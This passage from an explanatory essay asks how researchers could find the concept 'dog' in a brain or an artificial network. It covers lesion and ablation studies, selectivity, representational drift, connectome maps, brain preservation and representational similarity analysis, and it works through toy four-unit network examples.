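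But the four-unit network can produce the same pattern without a separate store for each animal. Suppose it now recognises a dog only when its dog read-out, with weights (1,1,−1,0), exceeds 1.5, and a wolf only when a wolf read-out, with weights (1,−1,1,0), exceeds 1.5. Dog is (1,1,0,0) and wolf is (1,0,1,0), so each scores 2 on its own read-out. Removing unit 2 lowers the dog's score to 1 and leaves the wolf's at 2, so the network recognises wolves but not dogs. Removing unit 3 does the reverse. Neither unit stands for a single animal, since the fox, (0,1,1,0), uses both.

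This example weakens the inference that losing one concept but keeping similar ones favours dedicated cells, which earlier sections treated as fairly safe. A monkey that lost the concept of dogs but kept that of wolves might still have a population code in which the damaged cells mattered less for wolves. The experimenters would have to test foxes and as many other animals as possible before concluding that the cells were only for dogs.

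David Plaut found that opposite deficits can even follow damage in the same place. In *Deep Dyslexia*, Plaut and Shallice (1993) had used artificial networks to study a reading disorder in which a patient may read "river" as "ocean". One of their networks converted written words into meanings, and then meanings into pronunciations. In *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995), Plaut analysed the effects of cutting some of that network's connections at random.

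According to Malharin and colleagues, damage to the connections leading from the written word mostly impaired abstract words, while damage to the connections that help the network settle on a meaning mostly impaired concrete ones. But either kind of damage could have the opposite effect, depending on which individual connections were removed, so two simulated patients with equally severe damage to the same set of connections could show opposite deficits.

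Malharin and colleagues looked for the same effect in a simpler network. Its 51 letter units connect directly to 113 units for features such as "has legs" and "mammal", and the feature units also connect to one another. They trained ten versions on 80 words, including "dog", and made ten copies of each. In each copy, they then removed between 10% and 80% of the connections of one kind, chosen at random.

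After damage to the connections between letters and features, most of the 100 simulated patients did worse on abstract words than on concrete ones, but at every level of damage the reverse was true of some. After damage to the connections among the features, almost all did worse on concrete words. The network had therefore developed a partial division of labour during training. Averaging over many patients can reveal such a division even when results from individual patients are misleading.

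The standard for a double dissociation was lenient, because a network counted as showing a deficit even if it did only slightly worse on one kind of word. When 100 patients vary around an average, some are likely to do worse on the kind of word that most of them do better on. A large deficit in a real patient is better evidence. But researchers tend to publish the patients with the most striking deficits, and a few extreme cases might come from a group of patients who all have much the same kind of damage.

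The kind of damage also affects which knowledge is lost. Matthew Lambon Ralph and colleagues simulated disease in an artificial network built on the hub-and-spokes account. When they cut connections, the network lost knowledge of animals and manufactured objects about equally, as most patients with semantic dementia do. When they added random noise to the weights, it lost more knowledge of animals than of objects, as patients do after herpes encephalitis. They proposed that the two diseases distort the same store of knowledge in different ways.

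In *On Simulating Neural Damage in Connectionist Networks* (2020), Guest, Caso and Cooper tested how much this result depends on what the network has learned. They trained 20 networks on each of two lists of 48 things. Both lists contained birds, mammals, fruits, tools, vehicles and household objects, but the features of these things differed slightly between the lists. They then damaged the networks in four ways and tested whether the networks could name things from visual features.

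| Damage | After training on the first list | After training on the second list |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting connections | No clear difference | Objects worse |
| Adding noise to weights | Animals worse | Animals worse, by a smaller margin |
| Removing hub units | Animals slightly worse | Objects slightly worse |
| Shrinking all weights | Animals worse | Objects worse |

In the first list, birds and mammals had about 42 features each, and the manufactured objects about 25. In the second, birds and mammals had about 36 and were less alike. Guest and colleagues attribute the different results to differences like these. Similarly, a patient might have more difficulty with animals because of how many features animals have and share, combined with the kind of damage, even if no part of the brain is specific to animals. But the table also shows that a small change to a model's training list can reverse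 the result, so we should be careful not to read too much into a model that matches the patients.

Nick Chater, a cognitive scientist, concludes that double dissociation cannot serve as a general principle for discovering how the mind is organised. He still thinks individual patients' cases can be evidence against particular theories. For example, some patients can read familiar words but have trouble with made-up ones, which is hard to explain with some network models of reading.

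### A unit for cats that may not matter

In 2018 Ari Morcos and colleagues tested whether the units that respond most selectively to one category are also the most important. They compared a unit's average activation for its preferred category, a, with its average for all the other categories, b, and defined selectivity as (a − b)/(a + b). A unit that averages 0.9 for cats and 0.1 for everything else scores 0.8. They then ablated units and measured how much the network's performance fell. Selective units, such as those for cats, mattered no more than units whose responses had no obvious meaning. Similarly, unit 2 of the four-unit network looked specific to dogs, but removing it harms recognition of the dog no more than removing unit 1, which also responds to wolves.

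Morcos and colleagues' finding was influential because neuroscientists had long concentrated on selective cells, in part since they could record only a few cells at a time. Lindsay cites it along with later work in which strong selectivity sometimes went with worse performance. According to Hu and colleagues, Dipani and Ratan Murty (2026) also found that selectivity was a poor guide to importance.

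However, the result depends on how researchers measure importance. If a network sorts pictures into 1,000 equally common categories, misclassifying every cat lowers its overall accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, so a unit could be essential for recognizing cats and still look unimportant overall. Later in 2018, Bolei Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity poorly predicted its overall importance, but found that it helped predict how much the unit mattered for individual categories.

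Hu and colleagues report that Bau and colleagues (2020) also found units with recognisable meanings, and that manipulating these units changed what the network did. In a network that classified scenes, removing a few units important for one kind of scene, such as a ski resort, could damage recognition of that scene while leaving overall accuracy almost unchanged. So a dog-selective unit is worth investigating, but its selectivity does not show that it is important. To test that, researchers need to remove the unit and measure separately how well the network recognises dogs, similar animals and everything else.

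### When the rest of the system makes up for a loss

Even a well-chosen ablation can give the wrong estimate, because the rest of the system may respond to the loss. Language models contain attention heads, which carry information from earlier words in a text to later ones. Hu and colleagues describe work by Rushing and Nanda (2024), who ablated such heads and found that later components partly made up for the loss, to a degree that varied from one input to the next.

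Suppose a head normally adds 4 to the score for "dog", which totals 10. Removing the head should lower the score to 6, but if later components then add 2 more than they did before, it falls only to 8. A researcher who measures the head's importance by this drop would get 2, half of its normal contribution. The model's weights are frozen, so it hasn't learned to compensate; the later components behave differently only because their inputs have changed.

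In a living brain, the error can also go the other way. Otchy and colleagues (2015) studied a region involved in the song of zebra finches. When they silenced it suddenly, the birds' singing broke down at once, but when they destroyed it permanently, the song deteriorated and then recovered. According to Hu and colleagues, sudden silencing upset circuits further along the pathway, so the damage to the song was a poor measure of what the region normally did.

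Recovery alone doesn't settle this, because another circuit might have taken over the region's work. But the experiment shows why silencing a monkey's dog-selective neurons with light would not be enough to prove them necessary. If the monkey suddenly failed to recognise dogs, the silencing might have disturbed activity elsewhere in the brain. If a permanent lesion had no lasting effect, other neurons might have compensated. Researchers should compare sudden silencing with permanent lesions, and record from connected regions in both cases to see how their activity changes and whether it returns to normal.

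### Information that nobody uses

Decoding has a related problem, because it can detect information that a system doesn't use. In the four-unit network, unit 4 carried information about dogs that the read-out didn't use, and brains and larger networks can contain unused information too.

Grootswagers and colleagues (2018) could decode the category of a pictured object from activity across much of the human visual system, but activity in only some of these areas predicted how people categorised the objects. They measured how far each pattern of activity was from the decoder's boundary between two categories, such as animals and objects. If the brain relies on that pattern, pictures far from the boundary should be easier to categorise, and people should respond to them faster. In an area where this relationship is absent, the decoder may be using information that the person's decision did not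 use. Finding the relationship strengthens the case that the decision used the information, but the evidence is still a correlation.

In language models, researchers can remove the information a probe reads and see what changes. Elazar and colleagues (2021) did this for grammatical properties such as a word's part of speech, and found that a probe's accuracy in reading a property poorly predicted how much the model relied on it. A highly accurate "dog" probe would likewise be a reason to remove the information it reads and check whether the model then makes mistakes about dogs.

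### Inference steps for a claim about "dog"

Hu and colleagues propose principles for turning findings like these into an explanation of how a system works, which they base on mistakes that both fields have made. Researchers can follow the principles in a different order, or return to an earlier one when a result changes the question. Hu and colleagues have not shown that the principles lead to the right answer on a system whose workings are already known, which would be a useful next test.

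Suppose a team claims to have found "dog" in 300 neurons in a monkey's temporal cortex. They should first check how much the result depends on their measurements. They could repeat the analysis with new pictures, a different time window and a different threshold for counting a response. In artificial networks, replacing activations from one run with those from another can give different results depending on how researchers corrupt the input and score the output. An image optimised to activate a unit can look convincing but have little to do with the network's computation, which weakens one of the advantages that Olah lists for studying networks.

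The team could test whether single neurons are the right level of analysis by leaving the 300 neurons out of the data and checking whether a decoder can still tell dogs from wolves. Mattia Rigotti and colleagues did something similar in 2013 with recordings from the prefrontal cortex, and could still decode task information without the individually selective neurons. The same result for dogs would make a population code more plausible. The team could also test whether a subset of the 300 is enough to explain the monkey's choices.

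If changing the neurons' activity changes those choices, the team has evidence that the brain uses the information, but still needs to work out what the neurons do. They might detect the shape of a dog's muzzle or suppress the response for "wolf". Muzzle detectors should matter most when the head is visible and very little when the monkey hears a bark. Neurons that suppress "wolf" should matter when the monkey chooses between a dog and a wolf, but much less when the alternative is a car. The same kind of test would show that the Donkey Kong transistor doesn't serve only that game, because if it did, no other game would need it.

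The next question is how these neurons depend on other parts of the brain. Hu and colleagues give an example from mice, which have neurons on both sides of the brain that become active before a planned movement. In 2016 Nuo Li and colleagues briefly silenced one side, and its normal activity quickly returned. When they silenced both sides, the activity did not recover before the mouse had to move. Each side could apparently maintain the plan and restore it in the other. Silencing the dog-selective neurons on one side of the monkey's brain, and then on both, could show whether the two sides can restore each other's activity in a similar way.

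The team would also have to find out what stays the same in other animals and tasks. In language models, researchers have found that the steps of a computation can stay fairly consistent across training and model size even when different components carry them out. If a second monkey's neurons respond to dogs in a different pattern but separate dogs from wolves in the same way, the team should revise its original claim. The 300 neurons would be one monkey's way of representing dogs, and the way both monkeys' neurons separate dogs from wolves would be the better candidate for the concept.

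## Whether a brain can be held still

A researcher can save a network's weights, switch off the computer and load the weights a year later, and the network will recognise dogs exactly as before. Researchers could search an inactive brain for the concept only if its knowledge of dogs survived in a structure they could read. Otherwise they have to search a living brain, whose neurons would need to keep responding in the same way throughout the search.

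### Knowledge that outlasts activity

Some operations on the aorta require surgeons to stop the flow of blood to the brain. They first cool the patient, often to below 20°C, because a cold brain needs much less oxygen. *The Role of Deep Hypothermia in Cardiac Surgery* puts the safe limit for stopping the flow at 30 to 40 minutes. The brain's electrical activity can disappear during this time, yet patients can still recall long-term memories afterwards. In 2009 Percy and colleagues reported that patients with mentally demanding lives had kept their cognitive abilities. They were not studying knowledge of dogs, but someone would probably have noticed if a patient no longer knew what a dog was.

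Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025) argue in *What are memories made of?* that the brain therefore doesn't need continuous activity to retain long-term memories. How completely the activity stops is less certain. According to *Hypothermia during Surgical Treatment of Type A Aortic Dissection*, 75% to 88% of patients still have some electrical activity at 20°C, and in one study more than 95% of patients lost it only after cooling to 12.7°C. In *Consciousness in deep hypothermic circulatory arrest*, Ross, Jan and colleagues (2025) obtained usable recordings from only nine of 36 patients. Three of the nine had slow waves while their blood flow was stopped, although all nine had flat recordings at some point shortly before, during or after the stop. Even a flat recording doesn't prove that every neuron is silent, because electrodes on the forehead pick up only the summed activity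 of many neurons.

An experiment with roundworms avoids this problem. In 2015 Natasha Vita-More and Daniel Barranco trained young worms to respond to an odour, cooled them in liquid nitrogen and revived them. The worms still responded as trained worms do. Neurons cannot fire at that temperature, so the memory must have been stored in something that persists without activity. A worm's memory of an odour is far simpler than a person's concept of a dog, but the results from the patients and the worms support the same conclusion.

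These results don't show which structure holds the knowledge. Besides the strengths of synapses, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues list candidates including how easily each neuron fires, the insulation around nerve fibres, the mesh of molecules between cells and chemical changes that affect which genes are active. They also describe an experiment in which chilling mature hippocampal neurons made dendritic spines, the tiny bumps where many synapses sit, disappear. The spines reappeared in the same places when the neurons were rewarmed. If the same thing happens in cooled patients, which nobody has shown, the brain must store the spines' locations in some other form.

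The case for synapses rests mainly on more direct experiments. *A Structural View of AI Engrams*, a blog post by a researcher who looks for memory traces in artificial networks, describes one from 2015. Akiko Hayashi-Takagi and colleagues used light to shrink the spines that had grown stronger while mice learned a movement task. The mice lost that skill but kept another that depended on the same brain area. Abraham, Jones and Glanzman (2019) write in *Is plasticity of synapses the mechanism of long-term memory storage?* that the vast majority of studies support a role for synapses, but that conclusive evidence is still missing.

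### What a wiring map leaves out

If the knowledge is in the synapses, a map of every neuron and synapse might contain it. To make one, researchers cut a preserved brain into extremely thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each neuron from slice to slice. *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain* (2024) presents the first such map of a whole adult brain, that of a fruit fly. It contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million chemical synapses. A human brain has more than 600,000 times as many neurons.

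In 2025 the MICrONS project published a map of about a cubic millimetre of mouse visual cortex, with more than 200,000 cells and half a billion synapses. The researchers had already recorded the activity of about 75,000 neurons in the same tissue while the mouse watched films, and they found that neurons with similar responses were more likely to be connected. A map like this could show which neurons feed into a cell that responds to a particular animal, much as Olah and colleagues traced the inputs to the dog-head unit. In 2024 Alexander Shapson-Coe and colleagues published the largest map of human brain tissue so far, which covers a similar volume of temporal cortex that surgeons had removed from a patient with epilepsy. The images took up 1.4 petabytes, and a whole human brain is about a million times larger than the sample.

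Even a complete map would leave out things that researchers know about every artificial network, such as the strength of each connection. In the four-unit network, a wiring map would show that units 1, 2 and 3 connect to the read-out, and perhaps that unit 3 inhibits it. With weights of (1,1,−1,0), a wolf, (1,0,1,0), scores 0, which is below the threshold of 0.5, so it isn't classified as a dog. Changing the weights to (2,1,−1,0) would leave the wiring and the signs the same, but the wolf would score 1 and be classified as a dog.

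The images do contain some clues about how strong a connection is and whether it excites or inhibits. In 2021 Simone Holler and colleagues found that larger synapses in mouse cortex were stronger, so researchers can estimate strength from size. The fly map also includes predictions of which chemical each neuron releases, which helps show whether the neuron excites or inhibits others. Olah's 2021 complaint that a wiring map lacks this information is therefore less true now.

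A wiring map also lacks the rule by which each cell turns its inputs into spikes. If the read-out's threshold were −0.5 instead of 0.5, the wolf would pass even with the original weights. Real neurons have more complicated rules, which depend on the cell's shape and the proteins in its membrane. Chemicals such as dopamine can change the rule from one moment to the next. The same wiring could therefore support a narrow category of dogs when a person is calm and a broader one when the person is frightened and large animals look threatening.

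The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* offers the best test of how well wiring alone can predict neural activity. John White and colleagues published a wiring map of its 302 neurons in 1986. In 2023 Francesco Randi and colleagues used light to activate neurons in the worm's head one at a time and recorded how the others responded. The responses, measured across 23,433 pairs of neurons, differed from the predictions of a model based on the wiring. Some neurons signalled to others they had no direct connection with, by releasing chemicals that those neurons detected at a distance. The measured responses also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the wiring did.

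This is strong evidence against relying on a bare list of connections, but weaker evidence against richer maps that include strengths and chemical signals. Work on flies is more encouraging. In 2024 Philip Shiu and colleagues built a model of the fly's brain from the wiring map, using the number of synapses between two neurons as the strength of their connection. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues note that this model partly reproduced the fly's feeding behaviour. Janne Lappalainen and colleagues took the wiring of part of the fly's visual system and trained the unknown strengths until the model could detect motion. Many of its simulated neurons then responded as real ones do.

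Both successes involve behaviour or perception that flies share. A fly doesn't need to learn how to feed, so a model can reproduce feeding without capturing anything an individual fly has learned. A person has to learn what a dog is, and that knowledge may lie in differences in connection strength that the fly models ignore or fill in by training.

### What neuroscientists expect from a preserved brain

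Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists in 2024 about how the brain stores long-term memories. Of those who answered, 70.5% agreed that the brain stores them mainly through connections and synaptic strengths rather than through details within cells. About 46% thought it was possible in principle to read a specific memory, such as a password or a route through a maze, from a static snapshot of a brain's structure that included its molecules, and 32% disagreed.

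The survey also asked about a real preservation method that uses chemicals to fix the brain's molecules in place and then stores the brain at low temperature. Participants had to assume that it had worked perfectly. Their median estimate was a 41% chance that such a brain would contain enough information to decode at least some long-term memories, but few answers were near the median. They clustered around 10% and 75%.

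Many participants thought a snapshot would not be enough. Nearly half said researchers would also need to measure changing activity, and 43% said they would need to know about the animal's experiences and mental states. This resembles Putnam's problem of content, because someone who found a stored pattern might still not know it was about dogs.

One way round the problem would be to turn the structure back into activity with a whole brain emulation, a computer model that copies a brain's internal workings closely enough to behave as the original did. With its learning switched off, the emulation would be a frozen network. Researchers could show it pictures of dogs and wolves, record every simulated neuron and remove any of them. The survey's median estimate was a 40% chance that a preserved brain would contain enough information to build an emulation, if researchers also had recordings from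 other members of the species. With recordings from the same animal before it died, the estimate rose to 62%. Those recordings would help to supply the input-output rules that a map lacks.

The median participant expected an emulation of a roundworm around 2045, nearly 60 years after its wiring was published, and of a human around 2125. These dates are guesses about a technology that doesn't exist. Only 7% of the invited computational neuroscientists and 12% of the invited specialists in memory traces replied. Readers might suspect that enthusiasts were more likely to reply, because one of the survey's authors works at the European Biostasis Foundation and another has written a book in favour of preserving people's brains. However, the invitation mentioned only the neuroscience of memory, which makes this less likely. The survey did not distinguish memories of events from general knowledge,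 so it gives no separate estimate for a concept such as "dog".

Chemical fixing kills the tissue, but in 2025 Alexander German and colleagues reported that slices of adult mouse hippocampus could survive being cooled until they became glass-like, without forming damaging ice. After rewarming, the neurons could fire again and the synapses could still grow stronger with use. The machinery for learning can therefore survive a complete stop in activity, at least in a thin slice. The experiment couldn't test whether anything the mouse had learned was still there, because a slice has no behavior to test.

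### Neurons that change while behaviour does not

Nobody can yet read a concept from preserved tissue, so researchers have to work with living brains. In a living brain, the set of neurons that responds to a thing can change over days and weeks, even if the animal behaves towards it as before. Neuroscientists call this representational drift.

In *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017) followed the same neurons in five mice for up to a month. The mice ran through a virtual maze in which white or black walls at the start told them whether to turn left or right at the end. The mice had already learned the task and performed it nearly perfectly throughout. The neurons were in the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link what an animal sees to what it does. When the researchers silenced this area in other mice, the share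 of correct choices fell from about 85% to just above chance.

On a typical day, the activity of about 29% of the active neurons could predict which kind of trial the mouse was on. Only about 2% of these neurons could predict it on every day the researchers identified them. Some neurons lost their preference for one kind of trial and others gained one, but few switched to the opposite preference. The number of informative neurons stayed similar from day to day, as did the accuracy of predictions from the whole population.

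*Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex* (Schoonover, Ohashi et al., 2020; published in *Nature* in 2021) found even greater change. The researchers recorded 379 neurons in six mice over 32 days while the mice smelled four or eight odours. Only 2.8% of the neurons kept stable responses. Responses in one set of trials explained 94% of the variation in another set from the same day, but only 8% in a set from 32 days later. A decoder that used the first 200 milliseconds after a sniff identified the odour 74% of the time on the day the researchers trained it. By day 32 its accuracy had fallen to 33%, compared with 25% for guessing.

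They also measured the angle between an odour's patterns on different days. An angle of zero means the neurons respond in the same proportions, and 90 degrees means the patterns have nothing in common. In the four-unit network, a dog's pattern would move 60 degrees if it changed from (1,1,0,0) to (0,1,0,1). The odour patterns moved about 1.3 degrees a day, after allowing for variation within a day. When the researchers paired one odour with a shock, the mice kept avoiding it, but its pattern drifted as quickly as the others'.

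If human neurons that respond to dogs drifted this much, a list of them would be nearly useless a month later, even though the person would notice no change.

### How behaviour can survive drift

A brain can tolerate some drift without adjusting to it. The four-unit network's read-out gives unit 4 a weight of zero, so if the pattern for dog changed from (1,1,0,0) to (1,1,0,1), the score would stay at 2. *Stable task information from an unstable neural population* (2020) discusses this idea for real neurons, whose activity can change in many directions without affecting a given read-out. In the four-unit network, even a change to (0,1,0,1) would leave dog with a score of 1, which is enough for the network to recognise it. But if the pattern became (0,0,0,1), the score would be 0, and the network would no longer recognise dogs unless the read-out's weights changed too.

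Driscoll and colleagues found that a fixed decoder became less accurate over the weeks they tested but still did better than chance. It stayed above chance because neurons more often lost or gained a preference than reversed it. For the mouse to keep performing nearly perfectly, its brain probably has to adjust its read-out gradually as the patterns drift. Researchers who want to follow a concept over months would have to adjust their decoders in the same way, and retest the animal often enough that the patterns change little between tests.

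Drift also depends on experience. In Schoonover and colleagues' experiment, the patterns for odours that mice smelled every day drifted less than half as fast as those for unfamiliar odours. When the daily exposure stopped, the rates became similar. If the same is true of people, the pattern for "dog" might drift more slowly than the pattern for "aardvark" in someone who walks a dog every morning.

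Researchers may be able to slow drift directly. GoodSmith, Madar and colleagues (2026) report in *The dentate gyrus controls hippocampal representational drift* that inhibiting cells in the dentate gyrus of mice markedly reduced drift in CA1, which receives signals from it. Much of the drift in CA1 therefore comes from its inputs rather than its own cells. This is the closest anyone has come to keeping representations in part of a living brain from changing, though inhibiting the dentate gyrus may also affect the animal's ability to tell similar experiences apart.

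### Is it drift or something else?

Part of the apparent drift could come from changes in the animal's behaviour or alertness. In *Contribution of behavioural variability to representational drift*, Sadeh and Clopath (2022) reanalysed recordings from mice that had watched the same 30-second film many times, in two blocks more than an hour apart. Activity in the visual cortex differed most between the blocks in mice whose pupil size, a sign of alertness, had changed most. The responses stayed fairly stable in mice whose behaviour had changed little.

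People also change where they look. *Changes in perceptual sampling contribute to representational drift* (Yuan, Serences and Aoi, 2026) tracked the gaze of 14 adults who looked at some of the same images repeatedly over two to four weeks. The further apart two sessions were, the more their gaze differed. A person who used to look at a dog's face might come to look at its tail, and different neurons would respond. Even a network with frozen weights would appear to drift if someone gradually changed which part of the picture it received.

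But Sadeh and Clopath's recordings lasted only hours, and behaviour doesn't seem to explain all the drift over longer periods. Driscoll and colleagues modelled each neuron's activity using the mouse's running, its position in the maze and other features of the task. Only about 7% of neurons kept a consistent relationship with these features across the 10 to 20 days tested. *Coordinated Representational Drift Across the Mouse Cortex* (2026) describes measurements of how mice moved and the forces they exerted at each point in a maze. If changes in movement caused the drift, it should have been greatest where movement changed most, but it was about the same throughout the maze.

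Measurement errors could also look like drift. If an electrode shifts slightly, a researcher may record a different neuron without noticing. Schoonover and colleagues compared the shapes of each neuron's spikes across days and found little change. In the same sessions, the same neurons' responses changed slowly for familiar odours and quickly for unfamiliar ones. This is better evidence that the drift was real, because losing track of the neurons would have affected both sets of responses.

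The amount of drift also varies between brain areas and between measures. *Stability and flexibility of odor representations in the mouse olfactory bulb* (2023) reports fairly stable responses over months in the olfactory bulb, which passes signals to the area that Schoonover and colleagues studied. In *How the olfactory bulb maintains stable odor manifolds*, Zheng, Yu and colleagues (2026) found drift there over seven to nine days, but the patterns for different odours kept similar relations to one another. *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity* (2025) notes that researchers may measure a cell's preferred stimulus, whether it responds at all, the similarity of firing rates or the accuracy of a fixed decoder. These measures may disagree. The paper also proposes that responses can drift without any change in synapses. If so, a change in activity would not prove that the brain's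 stored knowledge had changed.

### Concept cells over days

The evidence for drift comes mostly from mice, and from brain areas other than those most likely to hold general knowledge of dogs. Human evidence is limited because researchers usually retest a concept cell later the same day or, as with the Jennifer Aniston neuron, the next day. Drift as slow as that in mice would be hard to detect in so short a time.

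Brain scans can follow people for longer, although they average over many neurons. *Tastes and retronasal odours evoke a shared flavour-specific neural code* (2025) reports that decoders trained on activity in the insula, a fold of cortex involved in taste, identified tastes less accurately on a different day. Their accuracy for odours did not fall significantly. The drop for tastes was only just statistically significant, so it is weak evidence of drift in people.

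Monkeys provide the closest comparison for a visual concept such as "dog". In 2014 David McMahon and colleagues recorded face-selective neurons in the temporal cortex of monkeys and reported nearly unchanged responses over periods of up to a year. The result is less certain because they recognised each neuron partly by its pattern of responses to many pictures, so a neuron that changed a great deal would have looked like a new one. Still, they would probably not have found the same detailed patterns months later if most neurons there drifted as quickly as those in the mouse olfactory cortex. Drift may therefore be slow in the area where researchers would look for the concept "dog".

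Learning can also change concept cells. In 2015 Matias Ison and colleagues showed patients composite pictures of people at landmarks. Some neurons that had responded to the person but not the landmark began responding to the landmark too, sometimes after a single showing. This is learning rather than drift, because the patients' knowledge changed along with their neurons' responses.

A 2026 conference poster, *The Emergence of Concept Cells in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, describes an attempt to observe concept cells as they form. Patients learned to sort cartoon monsters into two families over several sessions and days. Before and after each training session, the researchers tested them on monsters they had not seen before, to check that they had learned the concepts and not just memorised examples. The patients learned quickly, and single neurons seemed to become selective for a family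 early in learning. The poster calls this neural evidence preliminary and does not report how many neurons became selective.

The experiment is promising because the researchers know when each concept began, which nobody knows for an adult's concept of a dog. To test stability, they would need to identify the same neurons on later days, after the patients had stopped improving, and check whether those neurons still preferred the same family. If other neurons came to prefer that family instead while the patients sorted the monsters equally well, that would be drift in a human concept.

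### Artificial networks change too

Artificial networks change too, because companies retrain their models and replace them with new versions. A direction that stood for "dog" in one version may not work in the next. Researchers can keep a copy of the old version, which neuroscientists can't do with a brain, but to keep using a list of features they have to check it against each new version, much as neuroscientists have to check their decoders.

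Even when a language model's weights are fixed, its activations for "dog" depend on the surrounding text. If a user says that "dog" means a kind of boat for the rest of the conversation, the model can use the new meaning without any change to its weights. Anyone searching for the concept in the model therefore has to run tests in many contexts, as they would with a person.

In practice, a language model doesn't always produce the same output from the same input. In 2025 Horace He and colleagues at Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, asked a model the same question 1,000 times, with settings that should have removed all randomness, and got 80 different answers. Computers round the results of calculations, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the way a server groups requests can change that order. When the researchers fixed the order, all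 1,000 answers were identical.

### What perfect instruments would not change

Suppose a device could harmlessly record every neuron in a person's brain for years and measure every synapse and chemical. Researchers would no longer have to estimate synaptic strengths from photographs, kill an animal to map its wiring, or lose track of a neuron when a patient goes home. They could follow drift day by day and update their list of dog neurons. They could also ask the person to look at the same part of each picture, and easily measure the remaining differences in gaze and alertness.

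But the device could not reset the brain. A researcher can show a network a photograph of a dog, remove a unit and show it the photograph again, knowing that nothing else has changed. Showing a woman the same photograph changes her brain slightly, so the next time she may remember the photograph or pay less attention to it. Averaging over many photographs reduces this problem, and so does testing some people in the opposite order, but neither gives two runs from exactly the same starting point.

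An exact emulation of the woman's brain could be reset, but researchers would have to show that it worked as her brain did. They would also be studying her concept of a dog as it was on the day of the scan. If her neurons drifted while she kept recognising dogs, the list of dog neurons in the emulation would gradually stop matching hers, even if both gave the same answer to every picture.

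## How alike the two kinds of representation are

If brains and networks represented dogs in the same way, researchers could find the concept in a network, where experiments are easier, and then know what to look for in a brain. Both can tell dogs from wolves, but they may do so in different ways, just as a calculator and a child can get the same sum right by different methods.

A finding from a network can still suggest an experiment on brains. The Transmitter's *Can an emerging field called 'neural systems understanding' explain the brain?* describes a network that Katharina Dobs and her colleagues trained to recognise both faces and objects. Disabling some of its units harmed only one of the two abilities. Nobody had found an area for food in the visual cortex, so the team trained a network on food as a comparison. They were surprised when it also developed specialised units. Other teams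 later found areas in the human brain that respond to food. This matched the network's result, but the evidence that brains have such areas came from studying brains.

Researchers would need to know that a brain and an artificial network share whatever a finding depends on before applying it from the network to the brain without repeating the experiment. If the finding is that the network represents dogs as more similar to wolves than to cars, the brain only needs to have similar distances between concepts. If the finding is about a unit that responds to dogs, the brain needs a matching neuron. If it is about what happens when that unit is removed, the rest of the brain must also depend on the matching neuron in the same way that the rest of the network depends on the unit.

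### Predicted responses and tables of distances

Researchers can compare a network with a brain by predicting the brain's responses from the network's activations. They show both the same pictures. For each recorded neuron or voxel, they find the weighted sum of the network's activations that best reproduces its responses, then test that sum on new pictures. They usually report the share of the explainable variance that the sum predicts. Explainable variance is the part of the variation in a neuron's or voxel's responses that recurs when the same pictures are shown again. No model could predict the rest from the pictures.

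The other main method compares the brain and the network without matching units to neurons. *Representational similarity analysis* (2008) introduced it because nobody knows which unit in a model should correspond to which neuron or voxel, or which voxel in one person corresponds to which in another. For every pair of items, researchers measure how much a system's responses to the two differ, and put the results in a table. They make one table for the brain and one for the network, then calculate how well the two correlate. According to *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis* (Nili, Wingfield and colleagues, 2014), such a table shows which distinctions a system emphasises and which it plays down.

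Suppose system A has two units and represents a dog as (2,0), a wolf as (2,1) and a car as (0,0). System B has the same three points, rotated 45 degrees around the origin.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (2, 0) | (1.41, 1.41) |
| Wolf | (2, 1) | (0.71, 2.12) |
| Car | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Distance from dog to wolf | 1 | 1 |
| Distance from dog to car | 2 | 2 |
| Distance from wolf to car | 2.24 | 2.24 |

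The distances are identical, so representational similarity analysis gives a perfect match, but no unit in A behaves like any unit in B. Unit 2 in A is active only for wolves, so an experimenter would call it a wolf unit. Both units in B are active for both animals. If A loses unit 2, it represents dogs and wolves identically, as (2,0), whereas B still represents them differently after losing either unit.

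As Kriegeskorte and Wei explain in *Neural tuning and representational geometry* (2021), the responses of individual neurons determine the distances, but different sets of neurons can produce the same distances. Two systems can therefore share a geometry without representing a concept in the same place. Someone who had found the wolf unit in A and knew that B had the same distances would still not know which unit to look at in B, and in this case B has no wolf unit.

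Predicting one system's responses from the other's doesn't reveal the difference either. Weighting the responses of B's two units by −0.71 and 0.71 and adding the results gives 0 for the dog, 1 for the wolf and 0 for the car, the same as A's wolf unit. Researchers can use this kind of sum to translate a direction in one system into a direction in the other, which in a sense gives them a location. But they can calculate the weights only if they have recorded from both systems.

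The two methods can also disagree. Suppose a network represents a dog as (2,0), a wolf as (2,0.1) and a car as (0,0), so that it barely distinguishes the two animals. A weighted sum can predict A's responses perfectly by multiplying unit 2 by ten. Representational similarity analysis would show a difference, because the dog and the wolf are 0.1 apart in the network and 1 apart in A.

### Monkeys, photographs and captions

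The best-known early evidence of a match comes from *Performance-optimized hierarchical models predict neural responses in higher visual cortex* (2014). Yamins, Hong and colleagues recorded from 168 sites in the inferior temporal cortex, the last stage of the main pathway for recognising objects, while two macaques looked at 5,760 images of objects on random backgrounds. The objects came from eight categories, of which the closest to "dog" was animals.

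The researchers tested thousands of small networks on the same images. Networks that sorted the objects better also tended to predict the neurons' responses better, with a correlation of 0.78 among those optimised for sorting. They then built a larger network, whose top layer predicted 48.5% of the explainable variance at a typical site, nearly twice as much as the best earlier models. The layer below predicted V4, an earlier visual area, better than the top layer did. The researchers adjusted only the final weighted sums to fit the neurons.

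Yamins and colleagues also tested whether category labels alone could predict the neurons' responses as well as the network did. A hypothetical model given every correct label predicted them less well. The network and the monkeys must therefore have shared more than the ability to tell animals from cars, perhaps including how they represented differences among the animals. The network still left about half the explainable variance in the neurons' responses unexplained.

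More recent work compares brains with language models. Doerig, Kietzmann and colleagues (2022), in *Semantic scene descriptions as an objective of human vision*, used brain scans of eight people who had looked at thousands of photographs of everyday scenes. Each photograph had captions by several other people, and a language network turned each caption into an embedding, a list of 512 numbers that reflects its meaning. In many brain areas, the distances between embeddings matched the distances between patterns of brain activity better than distances based on a list of the objects in each scene did. A caption can also describe how the objects are related, for example that a dog is chasing a ball.

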